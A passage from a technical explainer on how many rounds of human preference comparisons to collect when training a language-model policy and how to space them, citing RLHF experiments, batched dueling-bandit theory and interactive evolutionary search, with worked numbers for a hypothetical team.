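where each method has its own constants a and b. A larger b means that the policy's remaining losses shrink faster as comparisons accumulate.

Setting the two curves equal shows that the projection assumes the number of offline comparisons needed to match n chosen ones grows as n to the power k. Here k is the b of the exploration method divided by the b of offline collection. In the headline figures, 20,000 chosen comparisons match 200,000 offline ones, and a million match a billion. Fifty times as many chosen comparisons therefore match 5,000 times as many offline ones, so k = log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2.

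A small error in k would greatly change the projection. If k were 1.8, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold. The projection also depends on the offline curve staying accurate up to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

The same curves suggest a smaller saving on small budgets. The headline figures imply that about 7,000 chosen comparisons would match 20,000 offline ones, a saving of just under threefold.

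### Evidence for fewer rounds

*RLTHF*, a Microsoft study (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), made a much more modest recommendation. The researchers had a language model label every comparison in a dataset, fitted a reward model to those labels, and used its scores to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Human annotators checked some of these, and the corrected labels helped train the next reward model. Human answers for only 6% of a dialogue dataset raised accuracy on test comparisons from 74.7% to 89.6%.

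Xu and colleagues compared collecting human answers in several batches with spending the whole budget at once. Using several batches improved accuracy by up to 4.2%, but batches of 4% of the data showed no significant advantage over batches of 8%. Since each batch requires more computing time and another wait for annotators, they recommend about two. They call this part of their work preliminary.

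The answers in these experiments came from existing datasets, not from annotators working at the time. The researchers had first reversed 20% to 25% of the original human labels because a reward model disagreed with them. Labels cleaned in this way are easier for another reward model to learn than fresh human answers would be.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons, with an existing reward model as the simulated rater and eight ways of choosing questions. Smaller batches gave better and more stable results for the two methods that aim to estimate the last-layer parameters of the reward model being trained as precisely as possible. The other six methods showed no clear trend.

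The advice differs partly because some reward models take more computation to refit than others. Shen and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a language model's existing representations of the text. Refitting it to 10,000 comparisons took a few minutes, so they could recommend frequent refitting. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model for each new reward model.

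The two studies also tested different batch sizes. By default, Xu and colleagues used a quarter of each dataset, and their smallest batches were 4% of that quarter, or about 930 comparisons for summaries and 1,600 for dialogue. The largest batches Shen and colleagues tried were about the same size. Gains from using batches of fewer than 1,000 comparisons would therefore not contradict the finding that 1,600 works as well as 3,200.

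### Whether fresh outputs explain the disagreement

A more fundamental difference is that in Asghari and colleagues' online and periodic runs, the improved policy wrote new replies for raters to judge, while Xu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues drew every question from a fixed pool of existing text. Extra rounds in the fixed-pool studies could therefore improve the choice of questions but could not reveal what a better policy would write.

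Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come close to testing the effect of fresh outputs alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of its own replies, ranked by a reward model that never changed. What they varied was how often an up-to-date copy of the policy took over the writing. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges replies to everyday requests, the results were:

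| New copy of the policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53% |
| Every 10 steps | 82% |
| Every 5 steps | 79% |
| Every step | 83% |

Fresh outputs made a large difference, but refreshing them at every step was little better than refreshing them every ten steps. On a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, even refreshing every 100 steps was enough. The model trained offline solved 54% of the problems, while the models trained with refreshed outputs all solved 57% to 59%.

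This supports the idea that fresh outputs matter, with two reservations. First, training on the everyday requests lasted up to 1,500 steps, so refreshing every ten steps could mean up to 150 refreshes. Most teams could hold far fewer rounds with human raters, and the experiment doesn't show whether two or eight would be enough. Second, the reward model stayed fixed, so the experiment omits a main benefit of asking people again, which is correcting the reward model's mistakes about the new outputs.

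Extra rounds can help even when the pool of outputs never changes, so fresh outputs cannot be the whole explanation for their benefit. Using fixed pools, Xu and colleagues gained up to 4.2% from spreading their questions over several batches, and two of the selection methods in Shen and colleagues kept improving as batches shrank. In both cases, each answer helped to choose better questions later.

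| Study | Outputs to judge | Source of judgements | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | From the current policy when online | People | Offline or online collection | Online better on summaries, equal on style |
| Asghari and colleagues | From the current policy, except offline | Simulated rater | 1, about 8 or about 3,125 rounds | Every alternative much better than offline |
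| Lanchantin and colleagues | Refreshed at different rates | Fixed reward model | Steps between refreshes | Refreshing helped greatly, its frequency little |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed pool | Existing labels, partly reversed | One batch or several | Several better than one, finer batches no clear gain |
| Shen and colleagues | Fixed pool | Simulated rater | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | Smaller better for two of eight selection methods |

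A second round is therefore likely to help, because raters see what the new policy writes and the team can use earlier answers to choose its questions. The evidence that at least one further round helps is fairly strong. The evidence on whether eight rounds beat four is much weaker, because none of these studies varied the number of rounds within that range while the policy wrote new outputs.

### Rounds for a budget of 20,000 comparisons

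For the invented team, the drawbacks of extra rounds are easier to work out than the benefits. Suppose its ten raters each work six hours a day and take a minute per comparison. Between rounds, the team needs three working days to fit the reward model from scratch on all the comparisons so far, train the policy and check the results.

| Rounds | Comparisons on the starting policy's outputs | Comparisons processed in all fittings | Working days to the last answer |
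|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 15 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 90,000 | 27 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 210,000 | 63 |

Each extra round adds three days and 10,000 comparisons to process, but moves fewer questions away from the starting policy than the round before. Going from one round to two moves 10,000 questions, while going from four to eight moves only 2,500 and takes 12 more days.

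On these assumptions, two rounds are a sensible minimum for a summariser, and four are reasonable if the team can spare three weeks. Eight become attractive if training takes hours instead of days. For a simple change of style, Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that one round of about 5,000 comparisons could be enough.

The main drawback of online collection is that raters have to wait during training. With half an hour of training between batches of 64, the ten raters wait a total of about 1,555 hours. If the team pays them for waiting as well as rating, each comparison takes 5.7 times as much paid time as it would in a few scheduled rounds.

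Whether the extra hours are worthwhile depends on how good a policy the team wants. The curves fitted by Asghari and colleagues suggest that about 7,000 well-chosen online comparisons would give the same quality as 20,000 offline ones. If the team were satisfied with that quality, collecting the online comparisons would take about 660 paid hours, twice as many as offline collection. The team would break even only if it could cut the wait between batches to about 12 minutes or give the raters other useful work in the gaps.

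If the team wants the quality of 200,000 offline comparisons, collecting 20,000 comparisons online would take fewer hours, about 1,890 paid hours including waiting, against about 3,330 hours of rating offline. This calculation and the previous one assume that human raters would produce the same savings as the simulated rater. They also compare online collection with a single offline round, and a few rounds might capture part of the gain without the waiting.

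The team can get some of the benefit of small batches without training the policy more often. In a round of 5,000 answers, the policy could first write a large pool of summaries. The team could then refit a small reward model after every 500 answers, as Shen and colleagues did, and use it to choose the next questions from the pool. Refitting takes minutes, and raters could meanwhile answer questions already in the queue.

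## What theory says about learning from few rounds

The experiments do not settle how much a team loses by holding four rounds instead of eight. Theorists can prove answers for a simpler problem, in which the options are fixed and the learner only has to find the best one. Results from 2025 and 2026 bring the theory closer to covering a policy that generates new outputs as it learns.

### Dueling bandits and regret

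In a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits", a player has to try several machines with unknown payouts to find out which pays best. In a dueling bandit problem, each trial compares two options, and the player learns only which one won.

Suppose the invented team has written ten instructions for its summariser (K = 10 options) and wants to know which one raters like best. The theory assumes that one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. It beats option j with probability 1/2 + ε_j, where ε_j is the gap between them.

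Regret is the total loss, over all T comparisons, from showing options other than the best. A comparison between options i and j adds (ε_i + ε_j)/2 to regret, where ε_i is the probability that the best option beats i, minus 1/2. If the best instruction beats the second 60% of the time and the third 70% of the time, comparing the second with the third adds (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Comparing the best with itself adds nothing.

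A learner that can adapt after every answer can keep its regret to the order of K log T divided by the smallest gap. The gap is in the denominator because options that are close in quality are hard to tell apart. Detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons, and each adds about ε to the regret, so the total is about 1/ε.

### When the learner must commit to a batch

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, studied a learner that may react only a limited number of times. It has B rounds. In each one it commits to a whole batch of comparisons before seeing any of the answers. For this learner they found an algorithm whose expected regret is at most

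3K × T^(1/B) × log(6TK²B) × (sum of 1/ε_j over all the losing options)

They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. For any method with B rounds, there is some set of options on which its regret is at least of the order of

K × T^(1/B) / (B² × ε_min)

where ε_min is the smallest gap. Both formulas contain T^(1/B), the B-th root of the number of comparisons. For a million comparisons, it falls quickly as rounds are added:

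| Rounds | T^(1/B), in the upper bound | T^(1/B)/B², in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 100 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 0.014 |

If the number of rounds grows with log T (the natural logarithm, about 14 when T is a million), the factor stays near 2.7 however large T becomes. Even a round for every comparison would only reduce it to 1. For the invented team's 20,000 comparisons, log T is about 10, and the factor is 141 with two rounds, 12 with four and 3.4 with eight.

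The last column shows that using only two or three rounds guarantees a large penalty on some problems. With six rounds, the lower bound is too weak to prove any penalty at this T.

These factors describe how regret grows but don't predict its size. If all nine losing instructions had a gap of 0.1, the upper bound on regret for a million comparisons in 14 rounds would be about 165,000, which is more than the 100,000 for a learner that showed only losing instructions.

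### Eliminating the losers

The algorithm behind the upper bound works by elimination. Let q stand for T^(1/B).

1. In round r, compare every pair of remaining options q^r times.
2. Drop any option that loses to another by more than chance could plausibly explain. The required margin is the square root of log(6TK²B)/(2q^r), so it shrinks as the rounds get larger.
3. Repeat with the options that are left.

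Assuming that the observed win rates in each round are close to their true values, the schedule for two options and a million comparisons is as follows.

| Rounds | Size of each round | Comparisons before dropping a 65–35 loser | Before dropping a 55–45 loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, then the rest | 1,000 | never |
| 3 | 100, 10,000, then the rest | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 6 | 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | 1,110 | 11,110 |

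Two rounds happen to suit the easy case. In the hard case, the better option wins about 55% of the first 1,000 comparisons, but the rule eliminates the other option only if that share is over 59%. Both options therefore stay in for the remaining 999,000 comparisons, and regret reaches 25,000, compared with about 250 with three rounds.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. If a losing option survives a round, that round was too small to reveal its gap. The next round is q times as large, so the learner queries the option at most about q times as often as necessary before dropping it, where q is T^(1/B). With more rounds, q is smaller and the learner makes fewer unnecessary queries.

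A team can't always choose its batches, because its raters may be available only at certain times. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) covers the case where someone else sets the batches, but for ordinary bandits, which return a numerical reward for one option at a time. Its bound on regret is proportional to a number α that measures how unfavorable the schedule is. In the proof, the total number of trials after any batch is at most 1 + α times the total before it. A single batch much larger than the total before it can therefore make the bound too loose to be useful, even if there are many batches.

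A less demanding goal needs fewer rounds. For ordinary bandits, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that on the order of log log T batches are enough to keep regret near √T. For a million trials, log log T is only 2.6. But √T is 1,000 and log T is 14, so this guarantee allows much more regret than one near log T.

### Reducing the cost of many options

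Comparing every pair takes many comparisons when there are many options, since ten options make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. As a result, the worst-case regret of the elimination algorithm grows with K² log T, whereas the regret of the best one-at-a-time methods grows with K log T once T is large.

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) nearly closed this gap in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*. In each round, their new algorithm picks as its candidate the option that has clearly beaten the most others. Options that the candidate has clearly beaten face only the candidate. The rest still face every remaining option, in case one of them is the true winner. With ten options, once the true winner is the candidate and has clearly beaten the other nine, a round needs nine pairings instead of 45.

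Regret then grows with K² log² K + K log T, omitting the dependence on the gaps. The K² term no longer depends on T. If a run with ten options grew from a million comparisons to a trillion, log T would rise by about 14, adding about 140 to the new bound and 1,400 to the old one, before constant factors.

The gain depends on holding about log T rounds. The full bound also includes the term K² × T^(2/B), which with two rounds (B = 2) equals K² × T, more than any possible regret. In tests on real datasets, the algorithm with about log T rounds did almost as well as methods that react to every answer. The researchers also note that regret of this order is impossible with far fewer rounds, even if raters' preferences put all the options in a consistent ranking.

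### When the best option can change

All these results assume that the best option stays the best. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) compares this case with the adversarial one, in which rewards may change in any way at any time. It shows that, for ordinary bandits, regret in the adversarial case is at least of the order of T/B.

Their proof needs only two options and one change. Neither option gives any reward at first, but at a random moment one of them starts to give a reward of 1 per trial and continues to the end. If the batches are equal, each has T/B trials, and on average half a batch remains when the change comes. The learner committed to its choices for that batch without knowing which option would improve, so on average it misses at least half of the rewards left in the batch. This makes the expected loss at least a quarter of a batch,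 or T/(4B). Unequal batches increase the expected loss, because the change is more likely to fall in a long one.

For a million trials, the loss is at least 83,000 with three rounds and 42,000 with six, so doubling the number of rounds halves this minimum. The same change reduces the factor for a fixed target from 100 to 10. Matching a learner that reacts after every trial requires at least on the order of √(T/K) rounds, which is about 700 for a million trials and two options.

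The difference between fixed and moving targets comes from how long an answer stays useful. If the target is fixed, early answers remain true and each round rules out more options. Later rounds can be long because the remaining options are all close to the best. If the target moves, old answers can mislead, and the learner cannot detect the change until the round ends, so a long round late in the run is as risky as a long one at the start.

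Frequent feedback, at the other extreme from few rounds, can help a learner keep up with changing preferences. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if a learner corrects itself at the first mistake after each change, its number of mistakes is proportional to the number of changes.

A target can also move while raters stay consistent. One recent method for dueling bandits runs two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other, so each algorithm's rewards change as the other learns. Agarwal and colleagues could not adapt this method to batches because of the T/B bound.

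### From a list of options to a policy

A dueling bandit has a fixed list of options, so it includes nothing like distribution shift or a neural reward model that must score texts no rater has judged.

Regret is also an imperfect measure of what a team wants. A search engine loses something whenever a user sees a bad ranking, but a paid rater can judge a bad summary without harm, so the team mostly cares about the final policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that low total regret does not guarantee a good final policy, and it gives separate guarantees for the two in tasks where a robot acts over many steps. It assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a neural reward model.

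Several recent papers study policies trained with a KL penalty. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that regret can grow as slowly as log T if the policy follows the current preference model. This greedy approach is risky in an ordinary bandit because a few unlucky results can make the learner permanently abandon the best option.

The KL penalty prevents the learner from permanently losing an output. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward model keeps each output's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its starting value. At β = 0.2, the factor is 148. An output that began at 1 in 1,000 can't fall below 1 in 148,000, so the learner will eventually sample it again, though a team with 20,000 comparisons may run out before then. The same factor of 148 appears in the regret bound.

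That bound also depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all the earlier answers can still mispredict the next one. This dimension can be very large for flexible models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the dependence on it, which makes the theory more relevant to neural networks. But the paper's bound for numerical rewards contains the factor exp(2/β)/β, which is about 7 at β = 1 and 110,000 at β = 0.2. When the penalty is weak (small β), deliberately trying uncertain outputs therefore gives a better guarantee than greedy sampling.

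Neither result shows that a few rounds are enough. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues refits its preference model after every comparison, and the one that Wang and colleagues analyse for numerical rewards refits after every reward. A limit on refitting would not show it either, because a learner can refit rarely and still need raters throughout training, as in Ziegler and colleagues' online runs. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) distinguishes between how often answers arrive and how often the learner updates its estimates.

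### A few rounds with new outputs

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to periodic collection. It analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO). After each round, DPO fits the next policy directly to the raters' answers about the current policy's outputs, without a separate reward model.

Raters' answers are more informative when coverage is better, meaning that the current policy's outputs better represent what the ideal policy would write. Coverage is poor at first, so the first batch of queries must be large. Training on those answers moves the policy closer to the ideal, so the next batch is more informative. If each batch is large enough, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the batch size limits further progress.

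Let C be the coverage cost, which is high when coverage is poor. Let R be the largest distance the policy may have to travel, measured in its parameters, and let ε now be the error the team will accept. In the worst case, offline collection needs at least of the order of C/ε² comparisons. With new outputs in each round, the order is

- ln(R/ε) rounds,
- each with the larger of C and R²/ε² comparisons.

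With C = 1,000, R = 7, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, offline collection needs 100,000 comparisons, while collection in rounds needs about four rounds of 4,900, or roughly 20,000 in total. The resemblance to the invented team's plan is a coincidence of these inputs. The theorem multiplies the batch size by 52 and by terms that grow with the number of features, so a team can't use it to decide how many comparisons to buy. It does explain why the first few rounds of new outputs could produce most of the gain, as the experiments in the previous section suggest.

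Under a further assumption about coverage, varying the batch sizes reduces the number of rounds to order ln R, regardless of the target accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also designed a method that needs only two rounds. In each round, half of the outputs come from the current policy and half from a fixed design, computed before training, that spreads the questions evenly over all the features that might matter. The number of comparisons needed then no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. An earlier method with a similar guarantee needed more rounds as the number of features grew.

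*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another two-stage algorithm, which needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons but relies on good coverage from the start.

The two-round design would be hard to use on a real language model. It has to find the best spread of outputs for every possible prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether this step can be avoided. It also assumes that the ideal policy differs from the starting one only through a weighted sum of known features. The result shows that two rounds can be enough when the team knows in advance which features matter, but teams rarely know this about what makes a summary good.

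### Raters who share a mistake

The theorems allow for random errors, which average out over more comparisons. Their guarantees are much weaker when the errors point the same way. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) considers a learner that receives C misleading answers (C here is a count, not coverage). With d features, regret is at least on the order of d√T + dC. If a constant share of the answers is misleading, the second term grows in proportion to T, and asking more questions doesn't reduce the average loss.

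Extra rounds don't correct raters' consistent errors either. Kim and colleagues assume that every answer follows the true preferences according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and they note that when this assumption fails, the policy converges to whatever preferences the answers express. If the hypothetical team's raters consistently mistake padding for thoroughness, the summariser will learn to pad even if the four rounds are well planned.

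## Spacing the rounds over training

Once a team has chosen the number of rounds, it can spread them evenly over policy training, hold most of them early, or hold each one when a measurement suggests that the reward model is out of date. The bandit results support long late batches if the best option stays fixed, but suggest avoiding them if it can change. Policy training resembles both cases, because the raters' standards may be stable while the outputs they judge keep changing.

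### Equal intervals

The simplest rule divides policy training into equal parts and holds a round before each one. If the invented team trains its summariser for 4,000 steps with four rounds, raters answer 5,000 questions before training starts and another 5,000 after each of steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The team can book its raters well in advance. The weekly schedules at Anthropic and Meta also spaced rounds evenly, but by calendar time instead of training steps.

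The weakness of this rule is that the same number of steps can change the policy by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. A timetable that suited one run could therefore be too slow for another with identical settings. How quickly the policy changes can also vary within a run, for example if the developers lower the learning rate (the size of each training step).

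### Asking more at the start

Many schedules put more of the questions early in training. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues required a minimum number of answers before each training episode, in which the policy responds to one prompt. Before episode n, they needed

l(n) = N0 + (N − N0) × (1 − (1 − n/M)²)

answers, where N0 is the number collected before training, N is the total number of answers and M is the total number of episodes. Setting N0 equal to N gives offline collection.

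Suppose the invented team adopts this schedule with N = 20,000 and N0 = 5,000, and trains for 2 million episodes, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Halfway through, n/M is 0.5, so the team needs

5,000 + 15,000 × (1 − 0.25) = 16,250

answers. Three-quarters of the later questions fall in the first half of training. The required rate starts at 15 answers per 1,000 episodes, falls to 7.5 by the halfway point and reaches zero at the end.

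The gaps between reward models lengthen as a result. Ziegler and colleagues fitted a reward model before the first episode and 19 more times at evenly spaced numbers of answers. If the team divides its 15,000 later answers into 20 equal parts, it refits after every 750. Refit number k then comes at episode

n = M × (1 − √(1 − k/20))

| Refit | Answers so far | Episode | Episodes since the previous fit |
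|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5,750 | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| 5th | 8,750 | 268,000 | 57,000 |
| 10th | 12,500 | 586,000 | 69,000 |
| 15th | 16,250 | 1,000,000 | 95,000 |
| 19th | 19,250 | 1,553,000 | 185,000 |

The last reward model stays in use for the remaining 447,000 episodes, or 22% of training, which is nearly nine times as long as the first one.

Christiano and colleagues had used a similar approach two years earlier, under the name "label annealing". They wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also needed to keep correcting it as the policy reached new situations. For simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy. After T frames of training, they then asked questions at a rate proportional to

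2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) describes experiments in which human raters were asked questions less often as training went on. In the simulated robotics tasks, the rate was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far. It therefore halved after 2 million frames and fell to a quarter of its initial value after 6 million. For Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 questions were asked at the start, and the rate was then lowered in steps, using the same formula with 5 million in place of 2 million.

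The first answers matter so much because an untrained reward model could lead the policy into bad behaviour from which it could not recover. To reduce this risk in the Atari experiments, the researchers trained the reward model with 200 passes through the early comparisons before any policy training.

Under the declining rate, the total number of answers collected during training grows with the logarithm of 1 + T/5,000,000. The next table applies this curve and the one from Ziegler and colleagues to the invented team's budget, with 5,000 answers collected before training in each case. The Atari column assumes a run of 50 million frames and a smoothly falling rate.

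| Share of training completed | Constant rate | Ziegler and colleagues' curve | Christiano and colleagues' Atari curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,500 | 7,850 | 9,340 |
| 25% | 8,750 | 11,560 | 12,840 |
| 50% | 12,500 | 16,250 | 16,210 |
| 75% | 16,250 | 19,060 | 18,390 |
| 90% | 18,500 | 19,850 | 19,400 |

The two front-loaded curves almost meet at the halfway point. They differ more in the final tenth of training, which gets 150 answers under Ziegler and colleagues' curve and about 600 under the Atari curve, compared with 1,500 at a constant rate.

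The size of the first batch is a separate choice. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked 25% of their questions before training began, compared with 9% in their Atari experiments. For the invented team, 9% would be 1,800 comparisons. That is probably too few for a language model, since Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000.

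### When long late intervals are a problem

Lengthening the intervals makes sense if the policy changes more slowly as training continues. For example, suppose the summariser ends at a KL divergence of 64 nats from its starting policy, so that the square root of the divergence, d, is 8. Suppose also that changes in d add up, so that a policy moving from d = 2 to d = 4 ends up (4 − 2)² = 4 nats from where that interval began. Real policies may not move in such a straight line.

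With four rounds, equal intervals each take 25% of training. Applying the refitting formula above with 4 in place of 20 gives intervals of about 13%, 16%, 21% and 50%. The table shows how far the policy moves, in nats, during each interval.

| Policy's speed | Spacing | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant | Lengthening | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 16 |
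| Falls steadily to zero | Equal | 12 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Falls steadily to zero | Lengthening | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whether to space rounds equally or concentrate them early depends on the learning rate schedule and the strength of the KL penalty. Leaving the last half of training without a round is risky if the learning rate stays constant and the KL penalty is weak. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero, equal intervals will probably leave the first reward model in use for too long.

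In the Atari runs, the question rate fell faster than the learning rate. The learning rate fell linearly and would have reached zero at 80 million timesteps, but training stopped at 50 million, when it was still 38% of its initial value. By then the question rate had fallen to about 9% of its initial value, if one frame counts as one timestep. Late changes to the policy therefore got less feedback than early changes of similar size.

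That is risky because a policy can develop new behaviour late in training. If the summariser began padding its summaries at episode 1.6 million, after the last refit in the example above, it could exploit the error for the remaining 400,000 episodes.

Ziegler and colleagues also collected a second set of answers at a constant rate throughout training. Raters saw two outputs from the starting policy and two from the current one, and their choices showed how often the current policy won. The researchers could also add these answers to the reward model's training data. A small, steady stream of answers could help a team notice problems late in training, even when it has almost stopped collecting answers on its main schedule.

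People also have trouble following a smoothly declining feedback schedule. Christiano and colleagues' contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and could start up to 10 minutes early or late on the robot tasks and up to 30 minutes on the Atari tasks. They gave feedback at uneven rates, so the schedule was only approximate. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, a hopping robot's progress became irregular.

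On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often only matched simulated feedback that used 40% fewer answers. The researchers suggested that uneven timing partly explained the gap, because a burst of answers covers only the narrow range of situations the policy is in at that moment. Rating errors and disagreements between contractors could also explain it. Pausing policy training when answers run late, as Ziegler and colleagues did, protects the reward model but leaves computers idle.

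### A direct test of interval length

Interactive evolutionary search provides a more direct test of how often to ask. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs and produces each new generation by varying the better ones. When goals conflict, such as low cost and high strength, there is usually no single best design, so the search looks for the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. A person usually wants only a small part of this front.

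In *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a search that pauses at intervals to collect scores for a few candidates. A small neural network learns to predict the scores and steers the next generations towards the part of the Pareto front that the decision maker seems to prefer. The researchers tested intervals of 10, 25 and 50 generations, with 21 runs per setting. A fixed formula supplied the scores instead of a person, so fatigue did not affect the results.

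The researchers used two standard test problems, DTLZ1 and DTLZ2, and measured how close the search came to the point that scored best under the formula. Intervals of 50 generations gave unsatisfactory results on both. Intervals of 10 did poorly on DTLZ1, which has more than 14,000 local fronts, or sets of solutions that look optimal until the search explores further away. Intervals of 25, the researchers' default, avoided both failures.

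Li and colleagues attribute the failure at 10 generations to premature convergence, in which a search settles on one area before it has explored enough. Their steering rule shows how this could happen. The search follows a set of reference points spread over the possible trade-offs between goals. After each session, most of these points move half the remaining distance towards the ones that look most promising. If the same points keep looking promising, the spread shrinks quickly:

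| Interval | Sessions in 100 generations | Original distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 generations | 10 | 0.1% |
| 25 generations | 4 | 6% |
| 50 generations | 2 | 25% |

On DTLZ1, many candidates are still stuck on local fronts in early generations. If the part of the front that the decision maker would like best is also hard to reach, the candidates there may look worse than those elsewhere. The decision maker then scores the wrong area higher, and frequent sessions move nearly all of the search to that area before the better solutions appear.

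The method's choice of questions could also reinforce the mistake. After the first session, it queries raters only about the ten candidates that its current model scores highest, so it may never return to an area that the model scores too low.

Asking often need not have this effect if each answer changes the search less. Moving the reference points 24% of the way every 10 generations would narrow the search at the same rate as moving them 50% of the way every 25 generations. Li and colleagues tested different step sizes only with the interval fixed at 25, so their experiment can't separate the effect of asking often from the effect of taking large steps.

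Querying every 50 generations probably failed partly because the model of the decision maker's preferences had too few scores to learn from, and not only because each model stayed in use for longer. The DTLZ1 runs lasted 400 generations, which allowed at most 40 sessions at the shortest interval, 16 at the middle one and 8 at the longest. With about ten scores per session, that makes roughly 400, 160 and 80 scores.

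The shortest interval would have had the most answers and still did worse on DTLZ1, so the same objection does not apply to it. This result is more useful for choosing an interval because it shows that extra feedback can do harm when a system acts on it too early and too strongly. However, it comes from one artificial problem with a simulated decision maker, so the number 10 has no special meaning for other systems.

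### Leaving the start and end free of questions

Some evolutionary methods don't question raters early in the run. Ramírez, Romero and Ventura (2024), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, used a search to group the parts of a computer program into larger components, and engineers judged the resulting designs in sessions during the search. The first session came after a third of the generations, the last came with a sixth remaining, and any others were evenly spaced between them. Three sessions therefore come after 33%, 58% and 83% of the run.

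Ramírez and colleagues took this rule from an earlier interactive method called iTDEA. The first third gives the search time to find reasonable designs, and the last sixth allows the engineers' decisions to spread through the population. Li and colleagues also advise against early questions, because people can hardly judge poor candidates sensibly. In one of their experiments, the simulated decision maker made large random errors at first and smaller ones later. The search performed worse with larger errors, but the experiment did not compare early questions with late ones.

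Nine students and professionals took part in the software experiment and judged three designs at each of the three stops. In the early sessions they tended to reject a bad component or set an overall limit, such as the number of components. They approved good components more often later, as the designs improved. A team can therefore ask raters first what is clearly wrong and leave finer choices until the designs are better.

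A single answer could also have a large effect. Many participants decided that the program should have four components, and the search quickly discarded designs of other sizes. Without human input, the search ended up with two or three components. Such an answer would be riskier if participants gave it before seeing good designs of several sizes. But all nine participants had the same timetable, so the experiment can't show whether waiting until after the first third to ask questions works better than starting earlier.

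This advice differs from the front-loaded schedules, in which the first round is the largest, because the systems differ in what they can learn without people. Ramírez and colleagues' search could spend its first third improving three software metrics that a computer calculates. A policy trained only on preferences has nothing to learn from until raters have answered some questions, which is why Christiano and colleagues asked raters about an untrained robot's movements. A language model can usually write readable text before preference training starts, so its raters can make useful judgements from the first round.

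The two approaches agree more closely about the end of training. Under Ziegler and colleagues' curve, the invented team would collect only about 420 of its 15,000 later answers in the last sixth. Late answers have little time to influence the policy. But collecting so few is riskier when a learned reward model supplies the whole training signal, because by that stage the policy is likely to be furthest from its starting point and may have begun to overoptimise.

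### Changing the size of each round

A team can also ask more questions early by changing the size of its rounds. Suppose the invented team keeps four equal intervals but wants to follow Ziegler and colleagues' curve at the end of each one. It would ask:

- 5,000 questions before training
- 6,560 after a quarter of training
- 4,690 at the halfway point
- 2,810 after three-quarters

This leaves 940 questions for judging the final policy. The last reward model stays in use for only a quarter of training, which is an advantage over lengthening intervals. But the second round takes more than twice as long as the fourth, so the team needs more raters or more time in some weeks than in others.

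Tests of round size in evolutionary search favour larger rounds, but they don't hold the total number of answers fixed. Li and colleagues compared sessions of 5, 10 and 20 candidates and found that larger sessions could give better results. The interval between sessions stayed the same, so sessions of 20 produced twice as many answers in total as sessions of 10. Searches that used the decision maker's exact scoring formula always did best, which suggests that errors in the learned model were a large part of why the other searches did worse.

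Li and colleagues also describe earlier work by Battiti and Passerini, whose model needed a relatively large number of ranked solutions but only a few sessions with the decision maker. For a team with a fixed budget, this would favour a few large rounds over many small ones. The numbers don't apply to language models, whose outputs can vary in far more ways than a design described by three to ten measured goals.

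### Rounds triggered by distance

Setting a timetable requires guessing how fast the policy will change. A team can instead schedule rounds by measuring how much the policy has changed. In the simplest version, the team saves the policy that supplied each round's comparisons and starts the next round when the current policy's KL divergence from the saved one passes a set limit.

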